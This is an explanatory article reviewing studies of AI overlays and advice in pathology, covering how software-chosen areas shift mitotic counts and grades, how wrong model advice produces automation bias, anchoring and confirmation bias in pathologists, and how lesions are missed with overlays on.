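Simmat and colleagues describe the study as an evaluation in routine practice. The slides came from ordinary hospital work, with the usual imperfections, but the readers scored them for research after the patients had been diagnosed. The authors included staff of Primaa, the French company that makes the software. In an earlier account of the same experiment, *Evaluation du score mitotique des carcinomes mammaires infiltrants sur lame numérique*, Guichard, Simmat and colleagues (2023) left the question of time savings to later studies.

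### When false detections choose the area

Guichard and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Balkenhol and colleagues had two pathologists score 90 breast cancers. The pathologists agreed more closely when they counted dividing cells in an area chosen by software (kappa 0.81) than when they chose their own area under the microscope (0.69). But in tumours with few dividing cells, the software had sometimes chosen the area because of false detections. The pathologists saw only the area, not the detections, so they could not tell why the software had chosen it.

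Low-count tumours are vulnerable to false detections because the software looks for the area with the highest total on the slide. A tumour of 150 mm², the average size in the first dog study, has room for about 63 counting areas. Suppose the software makes an average of three false detections per area, scattered at random. At least one area would probably contain seven or more by chance. If the real hot spot contained four dividing cells, the software could easily rank the false cluster higher. In a tumour with 60 dividing cells in its hot spot, the same errors would hardly matter.

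Real errors are also less random than this. When Bertram and colleagues prepared their study, the software placed the counting area outside the tumour on 7 of 70 slides, mostly because of detections in normal skin, hair follicles or crushed tissue. The researchers excluded these seven slides, all of low-grade tumours, and later found another on which the area lay in crushed tissue. Their results therefore show how much a software-chosen area helps after most of the worst choices have been removed.

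An area full of look-alikes can mislead the pathologist as well as the software. This may be why readings of low-count dog tumours became less accurate in the second round, before the software marked any cells. Bertram and colleagues recommend restricting the search to the tumour and letting pathologists move the area or choose among three to five hot spots. Other researchers have planted labelling errors to test how reliably pathologists notice bad marks.

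### Grading cut-offs set from unassisted counts

Higher counts create a problem even when they are correct, because researchers set most grading cut-offs by comparing patients' survival with counts that pathologists made without help. Aubreville and colleagues point out that those pathologists may often have missed the area with the most dividing cells, so the cut-offs may be based on counts that were too low.

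*Breast cancer survival prediction using an automated mitosis detection pipeline* (Stathonikos, Aubreville and colleagues, 2024) describes a common scheme for grading breast cancer. Up to 7 dividing cells in 2 mm² give a mitotic score of 1, 8 to 14 give 2, and 15 or more give 3. The pathologist adds a score for the shape of the glands and another for the appearance of the nuclei. A total of 3 to 5 is grade 1, 6 or 7 is grade 2, and 8 or 9 is grade 3.

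Suppose a tumour scores 2 for its glands and 2 for its nuclei. The pathologist's own choice of area contains 8 dividing cells, and the true hot spot contains 13. The example below uses the recall from the dog study, 62% without marked cells and 76% with them, and leaves out false positives.

| Help | Dividing cells in the area | Cells counted | Mitotic score | Total score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
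| None | 8 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Area chosen | 13 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Area chosen and cells marked | 13 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The tumour moves from grade 1 to grade 2 although it hasn't changed. The assisted count is more accurate, but many of the patients whose survival defined the low-count group had tumours like this one, counted as 5. The patient's outlook may therefore be that of the old grade 1. Grade influences treatment in up to a third of breast cancers, so she could be offered treatment she doesn't need.

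The effect is extreme when the cut-off is very low. In one scheme for the dog tumours, only those with no dividing cells are in the group with the best outlook. Bertram and colleagues recorded a count of zero in 63 of 1,150 readings without help and in 3 with full help, so the group almost disappeared.

Multiplying the old cut-offs by a fixed factor would not solve this, because the increase differs from tumour to tumour. Choosing a better area raises the count a lot where dividing cells are clustered but very little where they are evenly spread. Guichard and colleagues cite research suggesting that digital slides can lower mitotic scores by 20% compared with a microscope, because the pathologist cannot refocus through the thickness of the tissue. Some of the increase with an overlay may therefore only offset this reduction.

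Stathonikos and colleagues applied the old cut-offs to fully automated counts from 912 breast cancer patients in Utrecht, after pathologists had roughly outlined the tumours. Patients with higher automated scores had significantly worse survival, as did those with higher scores from the original microscope counts. The researchers concluded that new criteria were unnecessary.

That conclusion is stronger for groups of patients than for individuals. The automated and original scores agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.5, which means many patients would have received a different score. The study also tested software working alone, whereas a pathologist with an overlay may count differently. When a pathologist corrected the detections in 30 cases, agreement with the original score rose from 0.21 to 0.43.

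Another option is to replace the old categories. *Applicability of mitotic figure counting by deep learning* used the number of dividing cells per square millimetre, without any cut-off, in 14,571 patient samples. Higher automated counts were associated with worse outcomes in six of the seven cancer types, all except bowel cancer. This is good evidence that automated counts are useful for prognosis, but doctors would still need to know how high a count must be to affect treatment. Bertram and colleagues think that each product and each level of assistance may need its own cut-offs. Setting these would require slides from patients with known outcomes, and the cut-offs might need to be checked again after a major software update.

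## Experiments in which the model's advice was wrong

Most reading studies compare total scores with and without an overlay, which can hide new mistakes. If a group of readers gets five more slides right with the overlay, they may have corrected five mistakes, or corrected 25 and changed 20 right answers to wrong ones. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to look at the readings in which the model was wrong, and there are very few of these when the model is accurate.

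Experiments with an accurate model produce few cases in which wrong advice changes a correct reading. Suppose six pathologists read 100 slides with a model that is right on 95. Only 30 of their 600 readings come with wrong advice. If the pathologists would have read 27 of those correctly on their own, and wrong advice changes their answer in one in nine, the experiment produces three such cases, all from the same five slides. The real studies had similar problems. LYNA marked every slide that contained a metastasis, and its readers dismissed the few false alerts on tumour-free slides. In Paige's first experiment, the software missed four cancers, so the three readers had 12 chances in total to repeat its mistake.

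Researchers study automation bias, the tendency to follow wrong machine advice, by planting errors in the model's output or by using a model that makes many errors.

### False labels among dividing cells

Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues (2020), in *Are fast labeling methods reliable?*, planted errors in the labels on images of skin tumours from dogs. Ten pathology experts first labelled the dividing cells without help. After a two-week break, they had to correct labels already placed on the same images. The researchers told them that a computer had produced these labels, but not that 149 correct labels, a fifth of the total, had been removed and 149 false ones added.

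The researchers sorted the false labels by how closely the cells resembled dividing cells, as scored by a model.

| Resemblance to a dividing cell | False labels left in place | Same cells labelled without help | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 71% | 14% | 57 points |
| Medium | 77% | 17% | 60 points |
| Strong | 84% | 26% | 58 points |

The experts would have mistaken some of these cells for dividing cells anyway, so the difference between the results with and without labels is the best measure of the labels' effect. It is nearly the same for all three groups. If the labels had mainly swayed experts who were in doubt, the effect should have been largest for the cells that looked most like dividing cells. More likely, the experts left many labels in place without looking closely. They also worked faster with the labels, taking 111 seconds per image instead of 338.

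Removing labels also made the experts less likely to find the cells. They restored 41% of the removed labels on the easiest cells, although they had found 66% of those cells without help. On the hardest cells, they restored 18% of the labels and had found 26% of the cells without help.

Even so, the experts' agreement with the correct labels rose from 0.43 to 0.70, because most of the labels they received were right. If this score is the number of cells marked in both the expert's labels and the correct ones, divided by the number marked in either, an expert who changed nothing would have scored 0.67, so the experts' corrections added only about 0.03 on average.

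The planted errors had little effect on the total counts, because the researchers added as many labels as they removed. The number of counts on the wrong side of a grading cut-off was 21 without the labels and 22 with them. Software that mostly adds false cells, or mostly misses real ones, would shift the count much more.

How well the experts caught errors depended on the task. In lung samples from horses with asthma, where the cell types look clearly different, they corrected 78% of the wrong labels. They classified 86% of the same cells correctly when they worked without the model's labels. Checking the labels was quick, and the wrong ones did little harm.

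The experts in this experiment were preparing data to train a model, not diagnosing a patient, and they could accept a false label by doing nothing. In the later dog study by Bertram and colleagues, pathologists had to click on every cell they wanted to count, including those the software had boxed, and they made slightly fewer false positives with the boxes than without them. The software in that study made fewer errors, so the two results are not directly comparable, but requiring a click for each cell is probably the safer design.

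Combining several readers is another possible safeguard. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, had 32 pathologists, trainees and other medical professionals look for dividing cells in 48 images of brain tumours, first alone and later with AI. The researchers then combined the assisted answers of three readers at a time by majority vote. Compared with a single assisted reader, the vote raised the rate of accepting correct advice that contradicted a first answer by about 9%, and the rate of keeping a correct first answer against wrong advice by about 31%. Precision rose from 0.82 to 0.90 and recall from 0.82 to 0.84.

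A majority vote removes errors when most readers reject the false mark, but adds them when most accept it. If each reader independently had a 77% chance of leaving a false label in place, as in the middle row of the table, a majority of three would keep it 87% of the time.

### Estimating the share of tumour cells

Before a laboratory tests a tumour for mutations, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. If there are too few, DNA from normal cells can hide a mutation and cause a false negative. Direct DNA sequencing needs about 25% tumour cells. Pathologists usually estimate the percentage by eye, and they often disagree.

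A team led by Emely Rosbach at the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt in Germany used this task in an online experiment and has published three papers on it. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of a pathology department. More than half had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage in 20 images, mostly of breast and bowel cancer, first alone and, two weeks later, with AI. The model was trained on breast cancer images. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made large errors on many of the others. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

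*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024; presented at the CHI conference in 2025) has the fullest description of the screen. In the AI round, readers saw the model's estimate as a percentage, for example 61%, beside pictures of the two cells in the image that the model had most confidently classified as tumour and as non-tumour. A slider switched on coloured dots over the tissue, rust red for tumour cells and teal for the rest. On timed images, a bar at the top of the page showed how much of the ten seconds remained. The tissue and the AI panel blurred after three quarters of that time, but readers could still enter an answer after the time ran out.

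The dots are an optional overlay, and the papers do not separately analyse the readings in which they were switched on. Every reader, however, saw the model's answer as a number. When a model outlines a suspicious gland, the pathologist still has to examine the tissue inside and decide, but a pathologist can verify a figure such as 61% only by counting cells. The experiment is therefore a good test of the figures that accompany some overlays, such as a suggested Grade Group or the percentage of Gleason pattern 4, but only indirect evidence about outlines, boxes and crosshairs.

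### Automation bias in 38 of 560 estimates

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of the 25% cut-off. The 28 readers made 560 estimates with AI. In 67 of them, the reader's estimate moved across the cut-off to the model's side. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The team reports the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%.

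The denominator is all 560 assisted estimates, including those in which wrong advice could not have replaced a right answer because the advice was right or the reader was already wrong. A more informative rate would count only the estimates in which the reader was right at first and the model was wrong. The papers do not report how many there were. If there were 150, readers switched to the wrong answer in 25% of them, and if there were 100, in 38%.

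The images came from public research collections, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. An April 2026 article in The Pathologist quotes a report that overstates what the 7% means by describing it as "real patients receiving wrong answers".

Some of the 38 changes and some of the 29 corrections may have had nothing to do with the advice. A pathologist who says 23% one day could easily say 27% two weeks later. To measure this variation, the team would have needed a second round without AI.

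Although the readers lost nine more right answers than they gained, their estimates moved closer to the correct percentages on average. The mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Practice may explain some of that, because the assisted round always came second. Both results are possible because most improvements do not affect the decision. If the correct figure is 45%, a reader who moves from 60% to 50% removes ten points of error but judges the sample suitable for testing either way. A reader who moves from 22% to 27% when the correct figure is 20% adds only five points of error but sends an unsuitable sample for sequencing.

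### When the advice repeats the reader's own mistake

Wrong advice can also do harm by reinforcing a mistake the pathologist has already made. People tend to give more weight to information that supports what they already believe, which is called confirmation bias. A pathologist whose estimate of the tumour cells is too high may stop doubting it after seeing a similarly high estimate from the model.

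In their second paper, Rosbach and colleagues examined final estimates that were more than five points off. When the model's advice was within 15 points of the reader's first estimate and wrong in the same direction as that estimate, the advice had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate and the first estimate had a weight of 0.25. When the advice was further away, the weights were 0.43 for the advice and 0.47 for the first estimate. Readers were also more confident when the advice was close (3.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.2).

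The weights are weaker evidence than they look, because it is hard to tell statistically which of two close numbers a third one follows. The researchers also selected the two groups by different rules, requiring errors in the same direction only for the first. A simpler measure of reliance differed much less, at 0.55 and 0.49. The difference in confidence is easier to interpret, though readers may have felt surer about those images from the start.

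Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far readers stayed from the advice. For each extra point of initial disagreement, the final estimate was 0.61 points further from the model's. They acknowledge that this pattern alone does not prove confirmation bias. A reader who gave all advice a weight of 0.39, whether or not it agreed with their first estimate, would produce the same figure.

Pathologists can reasonably be reassured when the model agrees with them, as long as the two opinions are independent. If the same feature of the tissue misleads both, the agreement is falsely reassuring. Comparing pathologists' scores with and without the model does not reveal this harm, because the answer is wrong either way.

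### Anchoring and the weight of advice

Anchoring is the pull of a number that a person has just seen on their own estimate. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a standard way to measure it, called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the model suggests 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20), or 0.5. Ignoring the advice would give 0 and adopting it completely would give 1. If 20% was correct, the case would also count as automation bias, because the pathologist crossed the 25% cut-off despite moving only halfway to the advice.

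The weight can fall below 0 if the reader moves away from the advice, or rise above 1 if the reader overshoots it. To avoid this, the team used a variant that divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. In the example, this is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), again 0.5. But the variant ignores direction, so if the reader disregarded the model and happened to say 16% the second time, it would give 0.14, while the original formula would give −0.2. The average in the experiment was 0.51, and ordinary variation between a reader's two estimates probably accounts for some of it.

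A regression analysis, which estimates how much each number contributed to the final answer, gave the advice a weight of 0.44 and the reader's own first estimate a weight of 0.55. That analysis has a similar weakness, because good advice and a careful second look are both close to the truth and would tend to agree even if the reader had ignored the model.

In 234 estimates, the advice was further from the truth than the reader's first answer. Readers still gave the advice a weight of 0.30 in these cases, compared with 0.74 when it was closer to the truth. They were therefore fairly good at telling helpful advice from unhelpful advice, but they did not fully disregard the unhelpful advice. At a weight of 0.30, advice that is 20 points too high would move a correct estimate up by six points.

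Giving advice some weight can be sensible. If a person's own estimate and the advice are independent and equally good, it makes sense to average them, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3, according to earlier research cited by Rosbach and colleagues.

### What the ten-second countdown changed

The three papers analyse the same 560 estimates, so their results do not independently confirm one another. Each paper reports a different effect of time pressure.

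| Bias | Measure | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Right answers lost, out of 280 | 19 | 19 |
| Automation | Mean error in those cases | 19 points | 28 points |
| Confirmation | Distance kept from the advice, per point of initial disagreement | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Anchoring | Weight of the advice in the regression | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent. The researchers conclude that it made the errors more severe, but each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

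The last two rows may show the same thing. Readers who give advice more weight keep less distance from it, so the increase in weight from 0.41 to 0.48 would by itself account for 0.07 of the observed 0.09 reduction in distance. The apparent weakening of confirmation bias may mean only that hurried readers relied more on all advice, which is close to what Rosbach and colleagues suggest. The team's simpler measure of reliance also rose significantly under time pressure.

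A limit of ten seconds per image creates a different kind of time pressure from hospital work. In a hospital, the pressure comes from the number of cases waiting, and the pathologist can decide which ones to spend more time on.

### Right and wrong predictions for liver cancer

*Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification of liver cancer* (Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues, 2020) tested a model's advice on eleven pathologists at Stanford University, three of them still in training. They had to distinguish the two most common cancers that start in the liver, hepatocellular carcinoma and cholangiocarcinoma. The difference matters because a liver transplant is a common treatment for the first but often unsuitable for the second. Each pathologist read 80 slides twice in a crossover design, once with the model's advice and once without.

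For an assisted reading, the pathologist chose an area of the tumour and uploaded a picture of it. The tool returned a probability for each diagnosis and a class activation map, a heatmap of the parts of the picture that counted most towards that diagnosis. The probability maps behind most overlays show where the tumour is, but here the pathologist had already found it. The experiment therefore tested the tool as a second opinion on the diagnosis rather than as an aid to finding the tumour.

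The model was right in 84% of the readings and the unaided pathologists in 90%. With the model's help, the pathologists' correct diagnoses rose from 790 to 804 out of 880, a gain that could be due to chance. The gain was statistically significant only when the researchers left out two pathologists who did not fit the study's experience groups, both of whom had done worse with the tool.

This small change was the net result of two large, opposite effects. When the model was right, assistance multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3. When it was wrong, assistance cut them to about a quarter. A pathologist who is right on 80% of slides without assistance has odds of 4 to 1. Wrong advice would reduce those odds to about 1 to 1, no better than guessing between the two cancers.

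Kiani and colleagues give separate percentages for easier and harder tumours, which readers can use to calculate the number of correct diagnoses. Grade 3 tumours are the hardest to diagnose because they look least like the tissue they came from.

| Tumours | Without help | With help, model right | With help, model wrong | With help, all readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 1 and 2 | 706 of 770 (92%) | 654 of 666 (98%) | 68 of 104 (65%) | 722 of 770 (94%) |
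| Grade 3 | 84 of 110 (76%) | 71 of 75 (95%) | 11 of 35 (31%) | 82 of 110 (75%) |

With the tool, the pathologists made 16 more correct diagnoses on the easier tumours and two fewer on the hardest ones. A difference of two is too small to mean much statistically, but there is no sign that the tool helped on the hardest tumours, where a pathologist would most want advice. The model was right only 68% of the time on those tumours, and the pathologists followed it more often there than on the easier ones.

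The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* describes the experiment as unusually clear evidence in liver pathology that the same tool can improve some diagnoses and worsen others. It adds that few researchers have studied how pathologists behave with such tools in practice.

### A warning that inexperienced readers ignored

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that warns pathologists when its advice is doubtful. The team came from French hospitals and universities and the company Tribun Health. Eight pathologists classified 115 throat biopsies as normal, low-grade or high-grade dysplasia (abnormal tissue that can become cancer), or invasive carcinoma. In the assisted round, they saw the model's answer, a confidence score labelled high or low, and a heatmap that they could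 switch on and off. The study was designed partly to see what happened when the model's answer was wrong.

The tool helped overall. In 312 readings of slides with carcinoma, the pathologists missed the cancer 54 times without help and 35 times with it. The model itself missed six of the 39 carcinomas, so the eight pathologists received dangerously wrong advice in 48 readings. They overruled it in 29 and missed the cancer in 19.

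In five of those 19 readings, the same pathologist had found the carcinoma without help. In the other 14, the pathologist missed it both with and without help, so correct advice from the model might have prevented the miss. Since total misses fell by 19 despite the five that the model's advice induced, the pathologists must have found at least 24 carcinomas with help that they had missed alone.

The model missed six carcinomas and gave a low confidence score each time. In the five misled readings, the less experienced pathologists nevertheless accepted answers as far off as normal tissue or low-grade dysplasia. Two head and neck specialists also missed a carcinoma but chose high-grade dysplasia, a less dangerous mistake. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up alert for low-confidence answers. That might work, but five readings are too few to show why the low scores didn't prevent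 these errors.

The pathologists were better at rejecting advice that wrongly indicated cancer. The model classified three high-grade dysplasias as carcinoma, two of them with high confidence, and the pathologists corrected all three.

### Who follows wrong advice

Experience seems to offer some protection. In the tumour cell experiment, Rosbach and colleagues found that reliance on the model fell by 0.06 with each of three steps in experience, making it about 0.18 lower for readers with over 15 years than for those with under five, a group of only two readers. Readers who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the model, while those who felt more confident with AI relied on it more. But in the liver experiment, wrong predictions misled both specialists and trainees.

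Studies of medical scans have similarly mixed results. The closest to a test of tissue overlays is *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers looked for bulges in the arteries of the brain. False marks were drawn on some of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as normal without the marks and 7 with them. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

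Experience helped less in a mammography experiment described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists category suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. As with the tumour cell percentages, the advice was a complete answer rather than a mark to check. That may be why even experts deferred to it so often, although the two scan studies also differed in many other ways.

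In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of X-ray images shown with an AI heatmap and yes-or-no verdict, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, it fell by 9.6 points.

Explaining the model to its users may not help much. In *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions* (2022), Meyer, Khademi and colleagues asked 116 pathologists and students to grade 12 prostate biopsies online. Participants were right 92% of the time with AI and 87% without, and information about the algorithm's accuracy and how it reached its decisions made no difference. Reliance on the AI was associated with a general belief that AI is useful, not with participants' opinion of this particular tool. According to CAP Today, the researchers recruited through an open Facebook group and did not check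 anyone's credentials.

### When help turns into harm

Advice improves accuracy if right advice leads readers to correct more errors than wrong advice leads them to make. The net effect depends on how often the model is right, how often readers are right without advice, how often right advice corrects a mistake, and how often wrong advice overturns a correct answer.

The example below is invented. It assumes 1,000 readings by a reader whose accuracy without advice is the same whether the model is right or wrong. It also assumes that right advice corrects 60% of the reader's mistakes and that wrong advice overturns a third of the reader's correct answers.

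| Reader alone | Model | Errors corrected | Correct answers lost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% right | 95% right | 57 | 15 | +42 |
| 90% right | 80% right | 48 | 60 | −12 |
| 98% right | 95% right | 11 | 16 | −5 |

In the first row, the advice is right in 950 readings. Without it, the reader would have been wrong in 95 of those, and with it the reader corrects 57. In the other 50 readings the advice is wrong, and the reader loses 15 of the 45 answers that would have been correct without it. With the weaker model, there are four times as many chances to be misled and slightly fewer mistakes to correct, so the advice causes more errors than it corrects.

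For this reader, the model's advice corrects as many errors as it causes when the model is right about 83% of the time. A model can therefore be useful even if it is less accurate than the reader, who is right 90% of the time. The reader who is right 98% of the time makes so few mistakes that the model would need to be right at least 96% of the time to break even. If wrong advice overturned only a tenth of that reader's correct answers, the break-even point would fall to about 89%.

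The published odds ratios from the liver experiment, which used real readers, are consistent with about 45 to 50 additional correct diagnoses where the model was right and 31 to 36 fewer where it was wrong. By this rough estimate, the tool would have stopped helping if the model's accuracy had fallen from 84% to about 79%. The results for grade 3 tumours, on which the model was right in only 68% of readings, fit that estimate.

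A model can lose five percentage points of accuracy when a hospital uses a different scanner or stain, or sees a different mix of patients. Software that helped on balance in the developer's study can therefore do more harm than good in the hospital that buys it. Even if it helps across all of a hospital's slides, it can do net harm on the difficult ones.

The balance counts all errors equally, although some matter more to patients than others. In the throat biopsies, missing a carcinoma is much worse than confusing normal tissue with low-grade dysplasia, so a hospital would need to calculate the balance separately for each kind of mistake. For most overlays, it would first have to collect the data. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, the 2026 study of a prostate model, describes automation bias in pathology as not yet fully characterised.

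## Lesions missed while the overlay was on

When a pathologist misses a lesion with the overlay on, the software may have marked it clearly, marked it faintly or not marked it at all. The remedy depends on which of these happened, because a better display can help pathologists notice marks they would otherwise pass over, but it won't help them find a tumour that the software never marked.

### Outlined tumours that pathologists still missed

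In the LYNA experiment, the six pathologists made 228 assisted readings of slides with micrometastases or macrometastases, and 16 were wrong. Twelve of the 16 errors were on just two slides, and the software had outlined tumour on both.

One slide contained a small macrometastasis. Steiner and colleagues describe bland-looking tumour cells and a stain that gave little contrast with the surrounding normal lymph tissue. The software drew a green, moderate-confidence outline around part of the deposit, and IHC confirmed that it was tumour. All six pathologists called the slide negative with the outline in view, compared with four of the six without it.

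Two pathologists found this tumour unaided but missed it with the overlay. Steiner and colleagues conclude that the overlay had no clear effect on how this slide was read, which is fair, because two changed readings could be ordinary inconsistency. But the green outline may have done some harm. Green meant that the software's evidence was weaker, and the researchers had told the readers to expect false alerts, so a reader who already thought the tissue looked normal could easily have taken the outline for another false alert. The readers were also noticeably faster on this slide with the overlay, so the outline did not make them study the area longer.

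The same pathologists correctly dismissed the false outlines on eight tumour-free slides in all 48 readings. These outlines were mostly around histiocytes, giant cells (large immune cells with several nuclei) and parts of germinal centres, where immune cells multiply. If the pathologists had trusted green outlines more, they might have caught the macrometastasis, but they would probably have reported some false positives too. In a hospital, they could order IHC whenever they could not identify the normal structure that caused an outline.

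The other slide contained more than 200 scattered tumour cells but no solid deposit. The software marked small parts of the area in green. Many of the pathologists reported isolated tumour cells or said they would order IHC, but none called it a micrometastasis. The reference pathologists chose that category only after counting cells on the IHC slide. The six readers mostly disagreed with them about the category, which an outline does little to help determine.

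Pathologists also reject correct warnings in prostate biopsies. In Paige's first experiment, more than half of the cancers that readers missed with the software were on slides it had correctly flagged. A misplaced crosshair could make this more likely, because a pathologist who checks only the crosshair will see benign tissue and have a good reason to dismiss the warning. According to the FDA's decision summary, when Paige tested the software alone on 311 slides with cancer or ASAP, it flagged 302 but put the crosshair in the wrong place on eight of the 302.

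### A micrometastasis with only faint marks

In the CONFIDENT-B trial, pathologists using Visiopharm's app overlooked two of ten micrometastases on the H&E slides. IHC then revealed both. The app had partly outlined one of them, but only in yellow and orange, its two lower categories.

Van Dooijeweert and colleagues assume that the colour of those outlines led the pathologist to skip them. However, the pathologists in the trial said they checked every mark unless they had already found an obvious metastasis. This pathologist may have skipped the marks on that occasion, or looked at them and taken the cells for normal. A display that makes marks quicker to check would help only in the first case. A recording of the pathologist's screen could have shown which happened.

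It would be understandable if pathologists skipped yellow marks, since someone who has dismissed hundreds of them has little reason to expect the next one to be tumour. The 100 specimens in the assisted group had about 945 slides with roughly 6,700 yellow marks, and only 25 of the specimens contained any tumour cells.

Besides the micrometastasis, the pathologists did not recognise some isolated tumour cells that the app had marked. Of the 11 specimens that contained isolated tumour cells but no larger metastases, the app marked the cells in five, but the pathologists recognised them on H&E in only three. They must therefore have overlooked or rejected at least two correct marks. For most patients, missing these cells makes no difference to treatment.

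### Tumours and other diseases without a mark

The app did not mark the other overlooked micrometastasis. The surgeon's instrument had burned that part of the node, and the tumour cells were visible only on the neighbouring IHC slice. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues argue that nobody could have found them on the H&E slide, so they report 0 missed micrometastases out of 24, although the app marked only 23.

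Leaving this case out is reasonable when judging the image model, which cannot detect cells that are not visible, but less reasonable when deciding whether to stop IHC staining. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues propose to stop routine IHC on nodes that look clear to a pathologist using the app, except in patients treated before surgery. Without IHC, neither of the two overlooked micrometastases would have been found. The researchers reply that IHC can miss metastases too, because five H&E slices and five IHC slices together sample only about 10% of the tissue block.

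An unmarked slide may also contain diseases that the model was not trained to find. Steiner and colleagues give lymphoma and infection in lymph nodes as examples. Lymphoma is a cancer of immune cells, which normally fill a lymph node, so a model trained to separate breast cancer from everything else could easily treat it as normal tissue. Models sometimes mark other useful findings by accident, but a hospital cannot rely on this to catch lymphoma. Visiopharm's app, for example, outlined capsular naevi, harmless clusters of mole cells in the outer layer of a node, and van Dooijeweert and colleagues report that this helped the pathologists notice them.

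Software can give different results on repeat scans of the same slide, even for the disease it was built to find. To test Paige Prostate's consistency, an operator scanned 35 cancer slides three times on one scanner. The software flagged all 35 after the first and second scans but only 34 after the third.

### Why total scores can hide over-reliance

Because the overlay saved readers time on tumour-free slides, Steiner and colleagues wondered whether readers might search unmarked tissue less thoroughly. Their experiment could not test this because every slide that contained a metastasis had at least one mark. A pathologist who ignored all unmarked tissue would have lost little or no accuracy.

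A larger experiment could also fail to reveal the problem if it reported only total sensitivity. The invented example below assumes 1,000 metastases, of which the software marks 950. The pathologist finds 80% of the metastases without the software.

| | Without overlay | With overlay, normal search of unmarked tissue | With overlay, hasty search of unmarked tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found among the 950 | 760 | 900 | 900 |
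| Found among the other 50 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 800 (80%) | 940 (94%) | 910 (91%) |

Sensitivity rises by more than ten percentage points with the overlay, whether or not the pathologist starts to search hastily. But a pathologist who does search hastily misses 30 metastases that they would have found without it.

A better test would take slides on which the software had marked a tumour, delete the marks, and compare how often pathologists find the tumour with that incomplete overlay and with no overlay. Marzahl and colleagues did something similar with labels on dividing cells, and their experts overlooked more of the cells than they had without labels. In the French throat biopsy experiment, wrong advice led pathologists to miss a few carcinomas that they had found on their own. Neither experiment tested outlines on whole lymph node slides, but both suggest that pathologists could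 miss tumours that such outlines leave out.

Routine prostate diagnosis also provides weak evidence that pathologists may miss lesions the software doesn't flag. At two English hospitals, Browning and colleagues had pathologists diagnose each case before seeing the output of Paige Prostate. The software had failed to flag 11 of the 321 cases with a final diagnosis of cancer or ASAP (3.4%), including two cancers. In a later phase at the same hospitals, pathologists could see the output from the start, and only 2 of the 392 cases with such a diagnosis had no flag (0.5%).

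Over-reliance could explain part of the drop. The final report served as the reference standard, so if the software and the pathologist both missed a cancer, the study would have counted the case as correctly benign. But the other nine unflagged cases in the earlier phase were atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP). Browning and colleagues suggest that pathologists may have looked harder and overthought some cases when they knew their reading would be compared with the software's. The later group of patients may also have had fewer doubtful biopsies. Independent pathologists would have to recheck the cases reported as benign to find out whether over-reliance contributed.

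### Where pathologists look

Recording what pathologists look at would test for over-reliance more directly. *PathoGaze1.0* (2025), a collection of eye-tracking and navigation data, describes navigation errors, in which the pathologist never brings the tumour onto the screen or never zooms in far enough to see it. A pathologist can also have the tumour on the screen without looking at it, or look straight at it and take it for normal tissue. When the software outlines a tumour, it can prevent navigation errors and failures to look at the tumour. When it leaves a tumour unmarked, its outlines elsewhere could make both mistakes more likely.

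Even without an overlay, pathologists view most of the tissue only at low zoom. At half a micrometre per pixel, one square centimetre of tissue would fill nearly 200 screens. Unaided readers in the LYNA experiment spent 137 seconds on a tumour-free slide, which would allow about 0.7 seconds per screen. A study of over-reliance would therefore have to compare how much tissue the same pathologists examine closely with and without the overlay.

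Eye-tracking has so far revealed more about reading without AI than with it. In *Eye Movements as an Index of Pathologist Visual Expertise*, a pilot study, seven pathologists read breast biopsy slides without AI. Those with less expertise in breast pathology looked at and returned to eye-catching areas that were irrelevant to the diagnosis more often. Bright outlines are meant to catch the eye, so they might distract less experienced readers the most. But in the study, repeatedly looking at the distracting areas was a poor predictor of a wrong diagnosis.

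*Ambient, real-time digitization and datafication of glass slide microscopy towards AI-at-the-microscope* lists measuring how AI changes pathologists' search patterns as a possible future use of navigation records. Radiologists have used eye-tracking much more than pathologists have, and some have begun combining it with other records to study AI's influence.

### What faster reading can mean

The time saved on tumour-free slides in the LYNA experiment does not show how thoroughly the pathologists searched them. Sixteen of the 24 slides had no marks. If the saving came mostly from those 16, the absence of marks probably reassured the pathologists, which can be sensible if the software rarely misses tumour.

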